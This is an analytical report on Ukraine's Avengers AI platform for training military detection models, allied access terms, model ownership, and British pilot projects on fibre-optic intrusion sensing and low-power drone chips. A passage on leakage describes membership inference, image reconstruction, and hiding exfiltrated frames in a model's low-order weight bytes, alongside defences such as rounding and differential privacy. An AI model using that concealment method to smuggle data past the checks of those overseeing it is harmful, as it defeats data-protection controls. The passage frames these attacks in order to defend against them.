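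By August 2026 the 70% figure applied to "all enemy targets", which would include infantry. People are much harder to find than tanks, so the detector has improved a good deal if it now finds 70% of all targets. But it is at least as likely that somebody reused an old figure with looser wording. The ministry has not said when it ran the test.

It also has not given results by target type, and an average can hide large differences. In a test with 80 vehicles and 20 soldiers, a model that found 68 of the vehicles and 2 of the soldiers would have a detection rate of 70%, although it would be nearly useless for finding infantry. It would suit a company that wanted to find artillery, but not one that wanted to warn troops of an approaching assault group.

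It would also help to know what counted as finding a target. A tank may be in view for hundreds of frames, and finding it in at least one is much easier than finding it in each one. If a model had an independent 20% chance of finding the tank in each frame, it would have an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten frames. The chances are not really independent, because whatever hides the tank in one frame usually hides it in the next, but the two ways of counting can still give very different scores for the same model.

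Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and howitzers, so labelling an object "tank" is not enough to identify it as an enemy vehicle. According to Andreasen, the person who reviews the alert can mark the object as friendly, enemy or unknown, using its position on the map to help decide.

Finding 70% of the vehicles in video that no one would otherwise have studied is a large gain, even with a fair number of false alarms. An operator with thirty feeds on one screen misses a great deal, and most of the other streams may have nobody searching them at all. The army's growing use of the detector suggests that its operators find it useful.

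### What moves the score

The number of pixels on the target matters most. At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a lens that covers 60 degrees captures about 60 centimetres per pixel. A seven-metre tank seen from the side is therefore about 12 pixels long, and a soldier is less than one pixel across. Zooming in to 10 degrees increases the tank to about 77 pixels and the soldier to five or six. A typical thermal image is only about 640 pixels wide, so at the same zoom the tank is about 26 pixels long and the soldier is two pixels across.

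Researchers commonly class an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and detectors do much worse on such objects than on large ones. The same model could therefore score far better on footage from low, zoomed-in drones than on footage from high, wide-angle ones. A developer who goes by the name Jack told Euromaidan Press that spotting a distant Shahed and following a quadcopter 200 metres away are separate problems, as are tracking by thermal camera at night and tracking by ordinary camera in daylight. He said each case needs its own training and tests.

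The ministry says in its article for Digital State UA that the detector can find camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or poor light. It may well do so sometimes, but the ministry has not published a test showing how far the detection rate falls from a clear summer day to a foggy one in November. The detector's score is also likely to drop for a while whenever Russia brings in new vehicles or cages.

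Speed can also limit accuracy. The ministry says the detector takes 2.2 seconds, which Digital State UA gives as the fastest time and Andreasen as roughly the time per item. That is fast enough to mark a howitzer on a map, but a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in that time, so a program that steers it has to work much faster.

That program also has to run on the drone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, describes models that run on small, inexpensive chips and that developers can quickly retrain as the battlefield changes. A model has to be small to fit on such a chip, and small models are usually less accurate. So a company's model won't necessarily match the detector in DELTA, even if it was trained on the same Avengers frames. It might do worse on a cheap drone,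 or better if it had only one kind of target to find.

### What Ukrainian companies have made of it

By the end of September 2026, seven weeks after the opening, more than 30 Ukrainian defence companies were training models on Avengers. The Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* that, according to the ministry, the companies' work had led to three products in successful use at the front.

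Three products in seven weeks would be very quick, even for this war, so some companies had probably started earlier. The ministry had already written in June, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that Ukrainian and international companies could train models through Avengers. A company may also have had a working drone and used the frames only to improve its software.

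The ministry did not name the three products or explain what it meant by "successful". It has described two common uses for models trained on the collection. One is terminal guidance toward a target an operator has picked. The other is autonomous target search, in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. The three products could do either of these or something else, such as search video for a headquarters.

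Andreasen writes that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the final attack by hand instead of using terminal guidance, because they hit more often that way. A good pilot can choose the exact point to hit and notices when the program has locked on to the wrong thing. The program is most useful once the video link starts to fail. A terminal guidance product can therefore be in use at the front even if the best crews turn to it only when they have to. More and better training frames could change that, which is much of the reason for having Avengers.

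### The Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine has a second platform for training military AI, the Brave1 Dataroom, which press reports sometimes confuse with Avengers AI Labs. Brave1 is the government's programme for supporting defence start-ups. The defence ministry launched the Dataroom in early 2026 with partners including the digital ministry, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

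The Dataroom started more narrowly, with daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, for companies developing interceptor drones. Detecting a Shahed differs from finding a howitzer under netting because a Shahed has little to hide behind but is small and fast, and the interceptor's camera is also moving. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom, over three times as many as the ministry reported for Avengers in September.

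UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* confuses the Dataroom with Avengers. It describes the Dataroom as a platform that gives Ukrainian companies and international partners millions of annotated frames from drone flights. That description fits Avengers much better, since the ministry launched the Dataroom for Ukrainian developers, with data on aerial targets. The difference matters for the British deal because Britain's announced access is to Avengers, and the Dataroom's 100 companies are not evidence of how well Avengers works.

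The distinction may not last long. In late November 2026 Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* that Ukraine would merge Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs to develop models for its forces, in particular for detecting and intercepting Shahed-type drones. A merger makes sense for that purpose because both collections contain aerial targets and developers would no longer have to apply twice. The platform Britain joined in September might then soon have different software and a larger share of pictures of the sky.

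## What British access allows, and in what sense it is a first

British companies will be able to train models on the Avengers collection but will not receive the collection itself. Readers of Downing Street's announcement could easily have thought otherwise, because it called Avengers a "database" and said British innovators would get the opportunity to "plug and play".

### Four things "access" could mean

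The most generous form of access would be for Ukraine to send Britain a copy of the frames and their labels. Developers there could combine them with other footage, correct bad labels and train any kind of model, including kinds not yet invented. Ukraine could forbid them by contract to pass the frames on, but it could not take the frames back, and it would depend on the security of every computer that held them.

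Ukraine could also let people view the footage without keeping a copy, for example on a terminal in a guarded room. A British intelligence analyst might learn a lot that way about how Russian crews hide their guns. Viewing alone would be much less useful to an AI developer, because the training program itself has to process the frames.

In a closed training system, the company never holds the footage. It sends its program to computers that Ukraine controls, which run it on the frames and return measures of the resulting model's performance, such as its detection rate and precision.

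Finally, Ukraine could train a model itself and hand over only the finished product. That might be enough for an army that just wants a detector for Russian tanks, but the army would depend on Ukraine for every update.

British participants can train and test their models inside the platform's closed computing environment but cannot download the dataset, Компьютерное Обозрение reported, citing the Ukrainian ministry's statement of September 2026. The ministry has not published how long it withholds the anonymised frames before companies can use them.

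"Plug and play" is partly fair, because a company can connect its own program to a large collection of data that others have already labelled. "Database" is more misleading, because people expect to look things up in one. The Declaration's "secure data and compute pathways", which Hromadske paraphrased as secure access to data and computing resources, is vaguer but closer to how the platform works.

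Closed training makes it harder for developers to diagnose errors. When a detector misses a howitzer, a developer would normally look at the image to see whether, for example, the netting was unusual or the annotator drew the box in the wrong place. A developer who sees only scores can't tell. The platform might show a few sample frames, but the ministry has not said so. Companies can partly compensate by testing their models on their own footage.

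### The way in under Resolution No. 310

The platform's legal basis is Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers Resolution No. 310, adopted on 12 March 2026, which sets up an "experimental project" for developing military AI. The Ukrainian law firm Asters summarised the rules in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. The ministry may let others use its software to train, configure, test and assess AI models, but may not give them direct access that would let them extract, copy, transfer or publish the contents of its databases.

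The ban on downloads is therefore a legal rule as well as a setting on the platform. Within this project, the ministry presumably could not waive it for an ally, though it might share footage under another arrangement, such as an intelligence agreement.

A foreign defence ministry can get access under a treaty with Ukraine or an agreement on the use of the software. Ukraine's government ruled out Russia and any state that has serious weaknesses in its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, is under EU restrictions on arms transfers, or is on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.

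Companies have a separate procedure. A company sends the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine a letter, in any format, with proof that it has no links to Russia and is not under sanctions. The ministry then has 30 days to review the proposal. Under the ministry's published criteria, no owner, ultimate beneficiary or manager may have ties to Russia, and the company may not own a business there or operate in occupied Ukrainian territory.

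The company must also be of an eligible type. Asters's examples are suppliers to the ministry's procurement service, contractors on state defence orders, and enterprises the state has recognised as critical to the armed forces. Few British start-ups would meet that condition on their own. They seem more likely to gain access through the British Ministry of Defence, which selects them by competition and puts them forward.

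That route requires a treaty or an access agreement, and the non-binding Declaration is hardly either. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the Declaration made British access possible and that Zelenskyy and Burnham signed a partnership agreement to carry it out. But the only AI document the two leaders are known to have signed is the Declaration. Either the report describes one document as two, or there is a second agreement that neither government has published. Under the Resolution, some agreement on access ought to exist, whoever signed it.

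When the ministry admits a company directly, the two sign a licence. Asters lists what this has to settle:

- the territory and period in which the company may use the software
- whether the company pays
- what it must keep confidential, and how the ministry checks that it complies
- who is liable for a breach, and how the parties resolve disputes
- whether the company may bring in subcontractors

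The licence is always non-exclusive, so no company can buy sole use of the platform. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for it. Asters mentions no such exemption for foreign companies, and neither government has said whether British firms will pay.

The Ukrainian authorities also have to complete export control procedures before a British company can start, even though the footage never leaves the perimeter. The Resolution's definition of military goods includes computer programs, databases and AI models, and the ministry needs an authorisation from the State Export Control Service to export them. A foreign company also gains know-how from using a military training platform, even if it takes no files away. The British company may need a British export licence as well, because it is uploading its own software to a Ukrainian platform.

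All this makes access slower than "plug and play" suggests, but it is still quick for military procurement, where a company can wait years for a contract.

### Who owns the trained model, and whether it can leave

The company supplies a model's design and training code, and Ukraine supplies the frames and labels. It is unclear under copyright law who owns the resulting model weights, so the contract has to specify the owner.

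No published document specifies who owns a model that a British company trains. Asters' list of what a licence must contain does not include ownership of the trained model. In April 2026 the Ukrainian government approved a policy on intellectual property in the defence industry, which stresses that contracts should specify who owns the results of development and who may use them. But the policy deals with technology that the public sector created or bought, so it does not clearly cover a model that a private British firm has trained at its own expense.

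Models must be able to leave the perimeter in some form, because a terminal guidance model has to run on the drone. If every model had to stay on the ministry's computers, the platform would be useful for little except searching video in DELTA. The three Ukrainian companies' products already in use at the front probably contain models that have left the perimeter.

A model that is allowed to leave the perimeter may still have to stay in Ukraine. The ministry could let a British company install its model on drones for the Ukrainian army but forbid the company to take the model to Britain. The Resolution lets the ministry do this through the territory clause in the licence and through export control. It is unclear whether the export check before a company gets access also covers the model it produces, or whether the model needs its own authorisation.

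A rule that kept the resulting AI in Ukraine would be hard to reconcile with what British ministers have said. In the August release, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called the partnership "AI sovereignty in practice" and spoke of "building our own capabilities". A month later, in a statement that Livingstone quoted, Narayan said it was "strengthening sovereign capability here in Britain". If Britain were not allowed to use the models, its engineers would still learn how to build them, but that would not add much sovereign capability, and ministers surely meant more.

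According to the release, the first pilot technology, which uses Ukrainian data, is also about to go into service at a British defence site. This shows that technology made with Ukrainian data can be used in Britain. It is little evidence about Avengers, because the pilot technology detects vibrations in buried cables and the Avengers frames are pictures.

Ukraine wants the models for its own army. When it opened the platform in March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine would benefit through faster development of autonomous systems and new technology for the front, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*. This is a guess, but the simplest arrangement that satisfies both sides would be for the company to own its model and for Ukraine to have a right to use it. That would also suit the companies, because few investors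 would fund a product that belonged to a foreign ministry of defence.

Even if British firms can take their models home, they will have to return to the platform to retrain them as Russian equipment changes. Ukraine therefore retains some influence after a firm has taken a model, although it cannot recall the model.

### What a trained model can reveal

The ban on downloads protects the frames, but training leaves traces of them in the model. If an unusual picture occurs many times in the collection, the model can memorise it, meaning that its parameters come to fit that picture in particular. Researchers have got image generators to reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data, and language models to repeat passages of their training text, including people's contact details.

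A detector reveals much less, because it outputs boxes and labels instead of pictures. It is also small. Suppose a detector for a cheap drone consists of 3 million two-byte numbers, or 6 megabytes. If it used all of that space to store the 5 million Avengers frames, it would have 1.2 bytes for each one, while a compressed video frame takes up about 100,000 bytes. The model can't contain the collection, although it might have memorised details of a few odd frames.

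One way to attack a detector is membership inference, in which someone who already has a picture tries to find out whether the developers trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on their training pictures, so the attacker compares the model's error on this picture with its error on similar pictures that were not used in training. This is a serious problem for a hospital, because the presence of a patient's scan in a dataset can reveal an illness. It matters less here, because Russia would need to have the Ukrainian frame already and would learn only that Ukraine had labelled it.

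A more ambitious attack, called reconstruction, tries to recover the training images themselves. The attacker starts with random noise and changes it step by step until the model reacts as it would to, say, a howitzer. The result is usually a blurred composite of many howitzers. Researchers have recovered recognisable training images from some small models, but doing this to a detector trained on millions of frames would be far harder. If it worked, the background might be more revealing than the target, since someone could match a tree line or a road junction against satellite images and work out where the drone had been, even if names and coordinates had been removed from the frame.

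The most damaging leak for an army is probably knowledge of the model's weaknesses. Some drones crash without exploding, and Russian engineers may be able to copy the model from the chip. They could then test it on photographs of their own vehicles under different nets and paint schemes until they found a combination it missed, without needing any Ukrainian footage. Models trained on the same data also tend to make similar mistakes, so a net that fooled one company's drone might fool another's. This risk grows with the number of companies and countries that use Avengers, even if they are all careful.

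A worse risk is that a dishonest company, or a spy inside an honest one, could take frames out hidden inside a model that looks ordinary. The training code that a company submits has to read the frames, and it could also write some of them into the model. In a model of 300 million numbers, each stored in four bytes, the last two bytes of each number affect only its least important digits. The code could overwrite those bytes with 600 megabytes of data, enough for about 6,000 compressed frames, and the model would work about as well as before.

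Engineers can take the usual precautions of reading the code before they run it, cutting it off from the internet, and limiting what goes back to the company, because even an error log can carry data out. The ministry could also round every four-byte number in a finished model to two bytes, which would erase any data hidden in the last two. Cleverer ways of hiding data would survive the rounding but can carry less.

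There is also a mathematical safeguard, differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra frame. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the extra frame can matter, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome becomes more than about 11% likelier because of the frame, so nobody who studies the model can tell with any confidence whether the frame was there. Engineers achieve this by capping the effect that each frame has on each adjustment of the model, and then adding random noise.

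This method is hard to apply to battlefield video because many frames can come from the same flight. The ministry may have taken a hundred frames from one flight, all showing the same position. The guarantee weakens with each related frame, and for a hundred of them ε rises from 0.1 to 10. The limit of 11% then becomes a factor of about 22,000, which gives no useful protection. Engineers can instead cap the effect of a whole flight, but they then need to add more noise to keep the same ε. Noise most impairs the detection of rare things, such as a new Russian vehicle, and these are often what the army most wants to find.

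The manufacturer can encrypt a model on a drone and use a chip that erases the key when tampered with. This adds to the cost of a weapon valued mainly for being cheap. The ministry has not said which of these safeguards it uses. The licence must provide for monitoring and liability, which gives the ministry a legal deterrent, though a lawsuit could not undo a leak.

### Earlier offers, and the German agreement

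British officials have called the access a first in different ways. In August, Downing Street said Britain was set to be the first international partner with access to Avengers. In September, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, went further and called it "world-first access to real battlefield data", as Livingstone reported.

Ukraine had made a very similar claim six months earlier. On 12 March, the day the government adopted Resolution No. 310, Fedorov announced that Ukraine was letting partners train AI on real battlefield data "for the first time in the world", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) noted that foreign allies and companies had been asking for the data. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*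 (2026) quotes the prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, as saying that weapons manufacturers would train on the ministry's platform without direct access to sensitive databases. Britain later got essentially the same terms. The March announcement was an offer to allies in general, though, and no country had yet taken it up.

Germany was next. In April Ukraine announced a data partnership with it that would give partners, in Fedorov's words, "access to unique battlefield data from DELTA and other digital systems" to train and improve AI models, Antoniuk reported. dev.ua also mentions a 2026–2028 partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on the digitalisation of defence.

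The German offer sounds broader than the British one because it covers other systems and DELTA itself, including its unit reports and video. But Fedorov's "access" could mean any of the four things it can mean for Britain. Germany might receive copies of selected data, or it too might have to use a closed platform. The announcement contradicts Streeting's claim, unless Germany had received nothing by September, but not Downing Street's, because it does not mention Avengers.

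The front-line data sets that the UK Government announced in June 2025 also count against Streeting's version. They seem to have been mostly soldiers' feedback, but they too came from a real battlefield.

DroneXL, a drone news site, wrote that Germany gained access to Ukraine's data four months before Britain, but that Britain was the first partner inside Avengers. Livingstone similarly writes that Ukraine had already shared training data from combat with allies, and that the new step was to let a foreign country use the machine-learning infrastructure. Livingstone's article opens with a less accurate claim from officials in London, that Kyiv had never before opened its wartime data to an outside government.

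An ally with access to the platform can return for new training frames each time Russia changes something, whereas a single batch of frames starts to go out of date at once. Platform access gives the ally less control over the data but a more current supply, which is probably better for training a detector.

Britain was the first state whose access to Avengers was announced, but a foreign company may have used the platform before any foreign government had a deal. The Ukrainian ministry was already describing it as open to international companies in June.

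The announcement came before British engineers had started work. When Livingstone reported on 25 September that the platform was opening to British companies, the British ministry was still inviting proposals. Selection was due to take several more weeks, and the selected companies then had to wait for Ukrainian export control.

### Denmark and the United States

Denmark joined twelve weeks after the Kyiv signing. On 17 November 2026, the Danish defence ministry announced that the Danish and Ukrainian defence ministers, Jeppe Bruus and Yevhenii Khmara, had signed a declaration on AI, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026). It also announced that the Danish armed forces had signed an agreement on access to Avengers. The Ukrainian side calls the declaration a letter of intent. InternetUA's *Україна та Данія уклали стратегічне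 партнерство у сфері військового ШІ* (2026) lists the parties to the separate access agreement as the Ukrainian ministry and Denmark's defence AI centre.

Denmark's arrangement came second but is more clearly documented. It consists of a political statement and a separate agreement on the use of the platform, as one would expect from Resolution No. 310, and both governments have acknowledged both documents. In the British case, only the Declaration is public.

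h.ua's *Україна та Данія домовилися про співпрацю у сфері ШІ для оборони* (2026) reported that Danish users will work in a protected environment without direct access to the dataset. They may train, adjust and evaluate models there, so Denmark has the same terms as Britain on the central point. Nordic Defence Sector describes the Danish access as "direct", but this must refer to the platform, not the frames.

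The British and Danish arrangements differ mainly in who trains the models. In Denmark, the armed forces' new AI centre runs the agreement and will invite companies and research institutions to take part. In Britain, the defence ministry selects companies, which train their own models. The British method should produce a wider range of ideas, while the Danish one makes it easier for the state to keep control of the results.

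Denmark has also been clearer about who will benefit. The Danish armed forces are to develop new models with Ukraine that both countries' forces can use, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). This leaves open who owns the models, but Ukraine would not be their only user. If Ukraine accepted shared use with Denmark, it would be strange for it to insist on keeping every model that a British company trains. B.T. also reports that Denmark did not specify in its announcement what military tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready.

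Ukraine and Denmark also plan a working group to coordinate their cooperation, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The Declaration with Britain does not provide for one. Neither Britain nor Denmark has published when its users first trained a model on the platform, so the Danes, who did not have to run a competition, may have started before the British companies.

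The United States had no comparable agreement when Britain signed. In July 2026 it had signed a statement of intent with Ukraine on exporting Ukrainian drones for American testing and eventually producing them jointly. DroneXL reported in late August that the statement did not open Ukraine's data archives and that no American agreement on Avengers had been announced. DroneXL found the lack of an American agreement the most striking thing about the British deal, since the United States leads the world in AI infrastructure.

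Americans have some access to Ukrainian data even without a government agreement. Palantir supplies the software for the Brave1 Dataroom, and an American drone maker may be able to buy labelled Ukrainian footage from Enabled Intelligence to train a tank detector.

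## The first pilot projects: fibre-optic sensors and low-power chips

Three British companies had pilot projects with Ukraine before Britain began choosing companies to use Avengers. On 24 August, the Prime Minister's Office named them as Sintela of Bristol, Mind Foundry of Oxford and Skyral of London, but its release described only two projects. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and the other concerns low-power AI chips for drones. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a separate group of up to 12 firms that Britain set out to select in September.

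### Who does what

Sintela makes the equipment that turns a cable into a sensor. The company was founded in 2017 and is still owned by its founders, according to its profile at ADS, the trade association for British aerospace, defence and security firms. Customers use its system, called ONYX, to monitor pipelines, power cables, railways and roads, and to detect intruders around important sites. US Customs and Border Protection uses it along the Mexican border. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sintela News & Updates*, which collects company announcements, lists an increase to $200 million in the ceiling on Sintela's contract to support the border system. A company with that kind of customer only loosely fits Downing Street's description of it as a "startup".

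The Record reported that Mind Foundry is an AI company and that Skyral sells modelling and simulation software. Mind Foundry appears to have some relevant experience, judging by the title of its blog post *AI-enabled Acoustic Intelligence for Counter-UAS*, which is about using AI to detect drones by their sound.

The government did not say which companies were working on which project. Neither did the defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, who confirmed only that the three firms were involved in two projects and that more were planned. DroneXL assigns the cable project to Sintela, which must be right given what Sintela sells. Mind Foundry might be writing the software that interprets the vibrations, and Skyral might be simulating intruders to test it, but this is guesswork.

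It is less clear who is designing the low-power chips. Lunden (2026), in *UK gets its hands on Ukraine's Avengers AI data*, writes that the three startups will develop them, but none is known for designing chips. They may be contributing software, or another company may be doing the design. Lunden also writes that the firms are working with Ukrainian counterparts, whom the British government has not named.

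### How a cable detects footsteps

The method, called distributed acoustic sensing, uses an ordinary optical fibre, which is a thread of very pure glass. The only special equipment is an interrogator, a box at one end of the fibre that contains a laser and a light detector.

The interrogator sends a short pulse of laser light into the fibre. The glass has tiny variations in density that formed as it cooled, and each one scatters a little of the light. Most of the pulse carries on, but a very small part returns to the interrogator from every point along the cable.

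The delay shows where the returning light came from. Light travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If it returns after a time t, it has covered the distance twice, so the distance to the point where it scattered is

d = (200,000 km/s × t) / 2

Light that returns after 50 microseconds has travelled 10 kilometres in all, so it comes from a point 5 kilometres away.

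The length of the pulse limits how precisely the system can locate something. A 100-nanosecond pulse is 20 metres long in the glass, and the light arriving at the detector at any moment comes from a stretch half that long. With this pulse, a 10-kilometre cable around a base works like a row of 1,000 sensors, each covering 10 metres, but needs power and electronics at only one end.

A footstep sends a vibration through the soil, which stretches and squeezes the nearby fibre very slightly. This changes the distance the light has to travel, so the returning light wave is a little ahead or behind where it would otherwise have been. Engineers call this shift a change of phase. For a stretch ΔL it is

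Δφ = 4π × n × ξ × ΔL / λ

Here λ is the wavelength of the laser light, usually about 1,550 nanometres, and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.47. The factor ξ, about 0.78, accounts for how stretching the glass slightly changes its refractive index. If a footstep stretches a 10-metre section by 10 nanometres, or one part in a billion, the phase changes by about 0.09 radians, or about 5 degrees, which a good interrogator can measure.

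One pulse gives only a snapshot, so the interrogator sends thousands a second and compares the light that returns from each. It has to wait for light to return from the far end of the cable before it sends the next pulse, or the returns would overlap. On a 10-kilometre cable this takes 100 microseconds, which allows up to 10,000 pulses a second. Footsteps mostly shake the ground at less than 100 cycles a second, so 2,000 pulses a second would be plenty.

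Sintela says in the Association of Pacific Ports' *About Sintela* that it can use fibre already in the ground, including telecom fibre that is carrying traffic. This could make installation cheap, because digging trenches around an airfield is expensive. But telecom companies usually lay cables in plastic ducts, which transmit vibrations less well than packed soil, and the cables may not follow the airfield's fence.

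### Where the AI comes in

With 1,000 sections and 2,000 pulses a second, the interrogator produces 2 million measurements a second, or about 350 gigabytes a day if each measurement is two bytes. Almost all of this data comes from wind, rain and traffic, so software has to pick out the few seconds that matter.

Engineers often turn the measurements into a picture, with position along the cable on one axis and time on the other. A person walking beside the cable appears as a slanting row of dots, about two per second, and the slope gives the walking speed. Digging produces irregular thumps that stay in one place. A lorry leaves a broad, continuous streak. Developers can train a model on labelled pictures like these much as they train one to find howitzers in drone video.

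Someone who crosses the cable at a right angle is harder to recognise than someone who walks along it. If the cable responds to footsteps up to 10 metres on either side, a person crossing at 1.4 metres a second is within range for about 14 seconds and takes fewer than 30 steps. The model has to distinguish those steps from those of a deer or a patrolling guard.

Researchers often report that their models classify more than 90% of events correctly. As with drone video, live use is harder than such tests, because almost nothing happens on a real perimeter. If the software checks each of 1,000 sections once a minute, it makes 1.44 million decisions a day. At an error rate of one in a thousand, guards would get 1,440 false alarms a day. Even at one in a million, they would get more than 500 a year, compared with perhaps one real break-in.

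Guards could tolerate one or two false alarms a day, because they can check the spot with a camera. Software can reduce the number by raising an alarm only when neighbouring sections show a consistent pattern over several seconds. Sintela advertises "near-zero nuisance alarms" on the Association of Pacific Ports' page. The claim is plausible for a quiet stretch of desert, but at a British airfield rain, badgers and jet engines could trigger false alarms. A useful figure would be the number of false alarms per kilometre per day at a site of that kind.

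The method has other limits. A single straight cable shows how far along it something happened, but not on which side. Soil type affects the signal, so a model trained on data from sand may do worse on wet clay. An intruder who cuts the cable stops all sensing beyond the cut, although the interrogator immediately shows where the cut is, so the cut also serves as an alarm.

### Which Ukrainian data?

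Downing Street says the cable project "uses Ukrainian data and UK technology", but does not say what the data is. It is unlikely to be the Avengers frames, since pictures of tanks do not directly help a system recognise footsteps from a cable's signal.

Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine collects massive amounts of data from acoustic sensors. NATO (2026) describes two of the networks that collect it, Sky Fortress and Zvook. Sky Fortress has about 14,000 sensors. The networks can track low-flying Shaheds by their sound and locate artillery up to 25 kilometres away by comparing when the noise reaches different sensors. Such data would suit Mind Foundry's interest in drone sounds well.

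A microphone on a mast records sound in the air, while a buried fibre responds to movement in the ground, so a model trained on the sound of a Shahed's engine would not recognise footsteps in fibre data. Developers might still reuse their methods for separating a faint, regular signal from noise, but they would need new training examples.

Recordings from fibre or ground sensors near the front would be more useful. Russian infantry often try to slip through Ukrainian lines on foot in twos and threes, so these recordings could include many people trying to avoid notice. British engineers can stage such crossings with colleagues, but it is hard to collect thousands of realistic examples that way. Drone video may have supplied the labels. If a drone filmed three soldiers crossing a cable at 02:14, developers could mark the vibrations from that moment as footsteps.

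The value of Ukrainian data to the British system therefore depends on a detail the government left out. Sintela was already selling intruder detection before the Declaration, so the system could probably work without Ukrainian data.

According to Rozouvan, the defence source told Janes that the UK was considering using the Avengers platform's data for "decision support and target identification functions", which neither pilot performs.

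### Guarding bases against protesters

Downing Street said the cables would protect bases "from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". This made protesters the first stated target of a partnership that the two leaders had presented as a response to Russia.

The government is presumably thinking of a case from the summer of 2025, when members of the direct action group Palestine Action got into RAF Brize Norton, a large air base in Oxfordshire, and sprayed two planes with red paint to protest against British involvement in Israel's war in Gaza. The government then banned the group as a terrorist organisation, the first time it had done this to a protest group, according to *Burnham to Use Ukrainian Military Tech to ‘Protect UK Bases From Protesters’* (Williamson, 2026), an article in the left-wing outlet Novara Media.

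A buried cable is good at detecting this kind of break-in. Suppose the aircraft stand 500 metres inside the fence. Someone running at 4 metres a second needs about two minutes to reach them, so an alarm at the fence gives guards about two extra minutes to respond. People who can reach a plane with paint could also reach it with explosives, and guards can't tell which they are dealing with until they get there, so it makes little sense to want a sensor that ignores protesters.

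The case based on foreign spying is weaker for this technology. The i Paper's *Putin is flying spy drones over critical UK sites* (2026) cites figures from ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, on drones that may have come from Russia's "shadow fleet" of tankers to watch critical infrastructure around Europe. ACLED counted 56 incidents in 18 months, up from 31 in the previous three years. The newspaper calls this an 80% increase, but the later period was half as long, so the rate rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level. That is worrying, but a buried cable is a poor way to detect drones. It would be more useful against someone who came on foot to plant a camera or listening device.

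Critics object mainly to the government's wish to watch protesters with technology developed for a war. Williamson's article puts this in its headline and notes that the system could spread to airports, prisons, railways and energy plants, as Downing Street suggested. Independent Australia's *Ukraine's battlefield AI could put Australian protesters under surveillance* raises the same concern about Australia, which could receive such technology through AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States.

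This objection is not very strong inside the fence. Nobody has a right to walk around a military airfield, and a cable that registers footsteps there is less intrusive than the cameras bases already have. It records no faces or voices that anyone could readily use, and on its own it does not show who is walking.

The objection is stronger outside the fence. People may lawfully gather on a public road beside a base, and a single cable along the fence can't distinguish someone on the road from someone on the grass inside, so it would register a peaceful vigil as well as a break-in. Guards would then turn their cameras toward the people there, and the combined record could show who came and when. The problem would be much larger at railways and airports, because most people near them are members of the public. If the police could use existing telecom fibre under city streets, they could follow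 the size and movement of a march without installing a new device that people might notice.

Downing Street has not proposed that last use, but the technology would allow it. The release contains no rule on how far from a fence the system may operate, how long anyone may keep the recordings, or whether the police may have them. Such rules would answer most of the objection with little loss of security, since guards need to know about a break-in as it happens and have hardly any use for month-old recordings of footsteps.

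On 24 August the system was "about to be rolled out" at one site, which the government did not name. UK Defence Journal also reported that it was expected there shortly. The most advanced pilot was therefore a trial that had not yet begun when the signing took place.

### Low-power chips for drones

Downing Street listed the second project among those already "rolled out", but said Britain and Ukraine "will" explore developing new chips. It announced no design, manufacturer or delivery date. The chips are meant to let drones, robots and other autonomous systems run for longer and respond faster.

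A chip running a model on video does a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a detector needs 5 billion multiplications per frame and processes 30 frames a second, for a total of 150 billion multiplications a second. If each multiplication uses 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), including the energy to fetch the numbers from memory, the chip uses 15 watts. If each uses 10 picojoules, the chip uses 1.5 watts.

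Reading a number from a separate memory chip can take hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Designers therefore try to keep the whole model in memory next to the processing circuits, and to store each number in one byte instead of four. Some chips also skip parts of the picture that have not changed since the last frame, which works well for a fixed camera but badly for one on a moving drone.

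The following illustrative energy budget assumes a one-kilogram quadcopter that has a 75 watt-hour battery and needs 150 watts to hover. The 15-watt computer weighs 50 grams with its cooling, and the 1.5-watt chip weighs 5 grams. The power needed to hover rises slightly faster than weight.

| | No AI | 15-watt computer | 1.5-watt chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to hover | 150 W | 161 W | 151 W |
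| Power for the AI | 0 W | 15 W | 1.5 W |
| Total in flight | 150 W | 176 W | 153 W |
| Flight time | 30 min | 25.5 min | 29.5 min |
| Time running only the AI on the ground | – | 5 hours | 50 hours |

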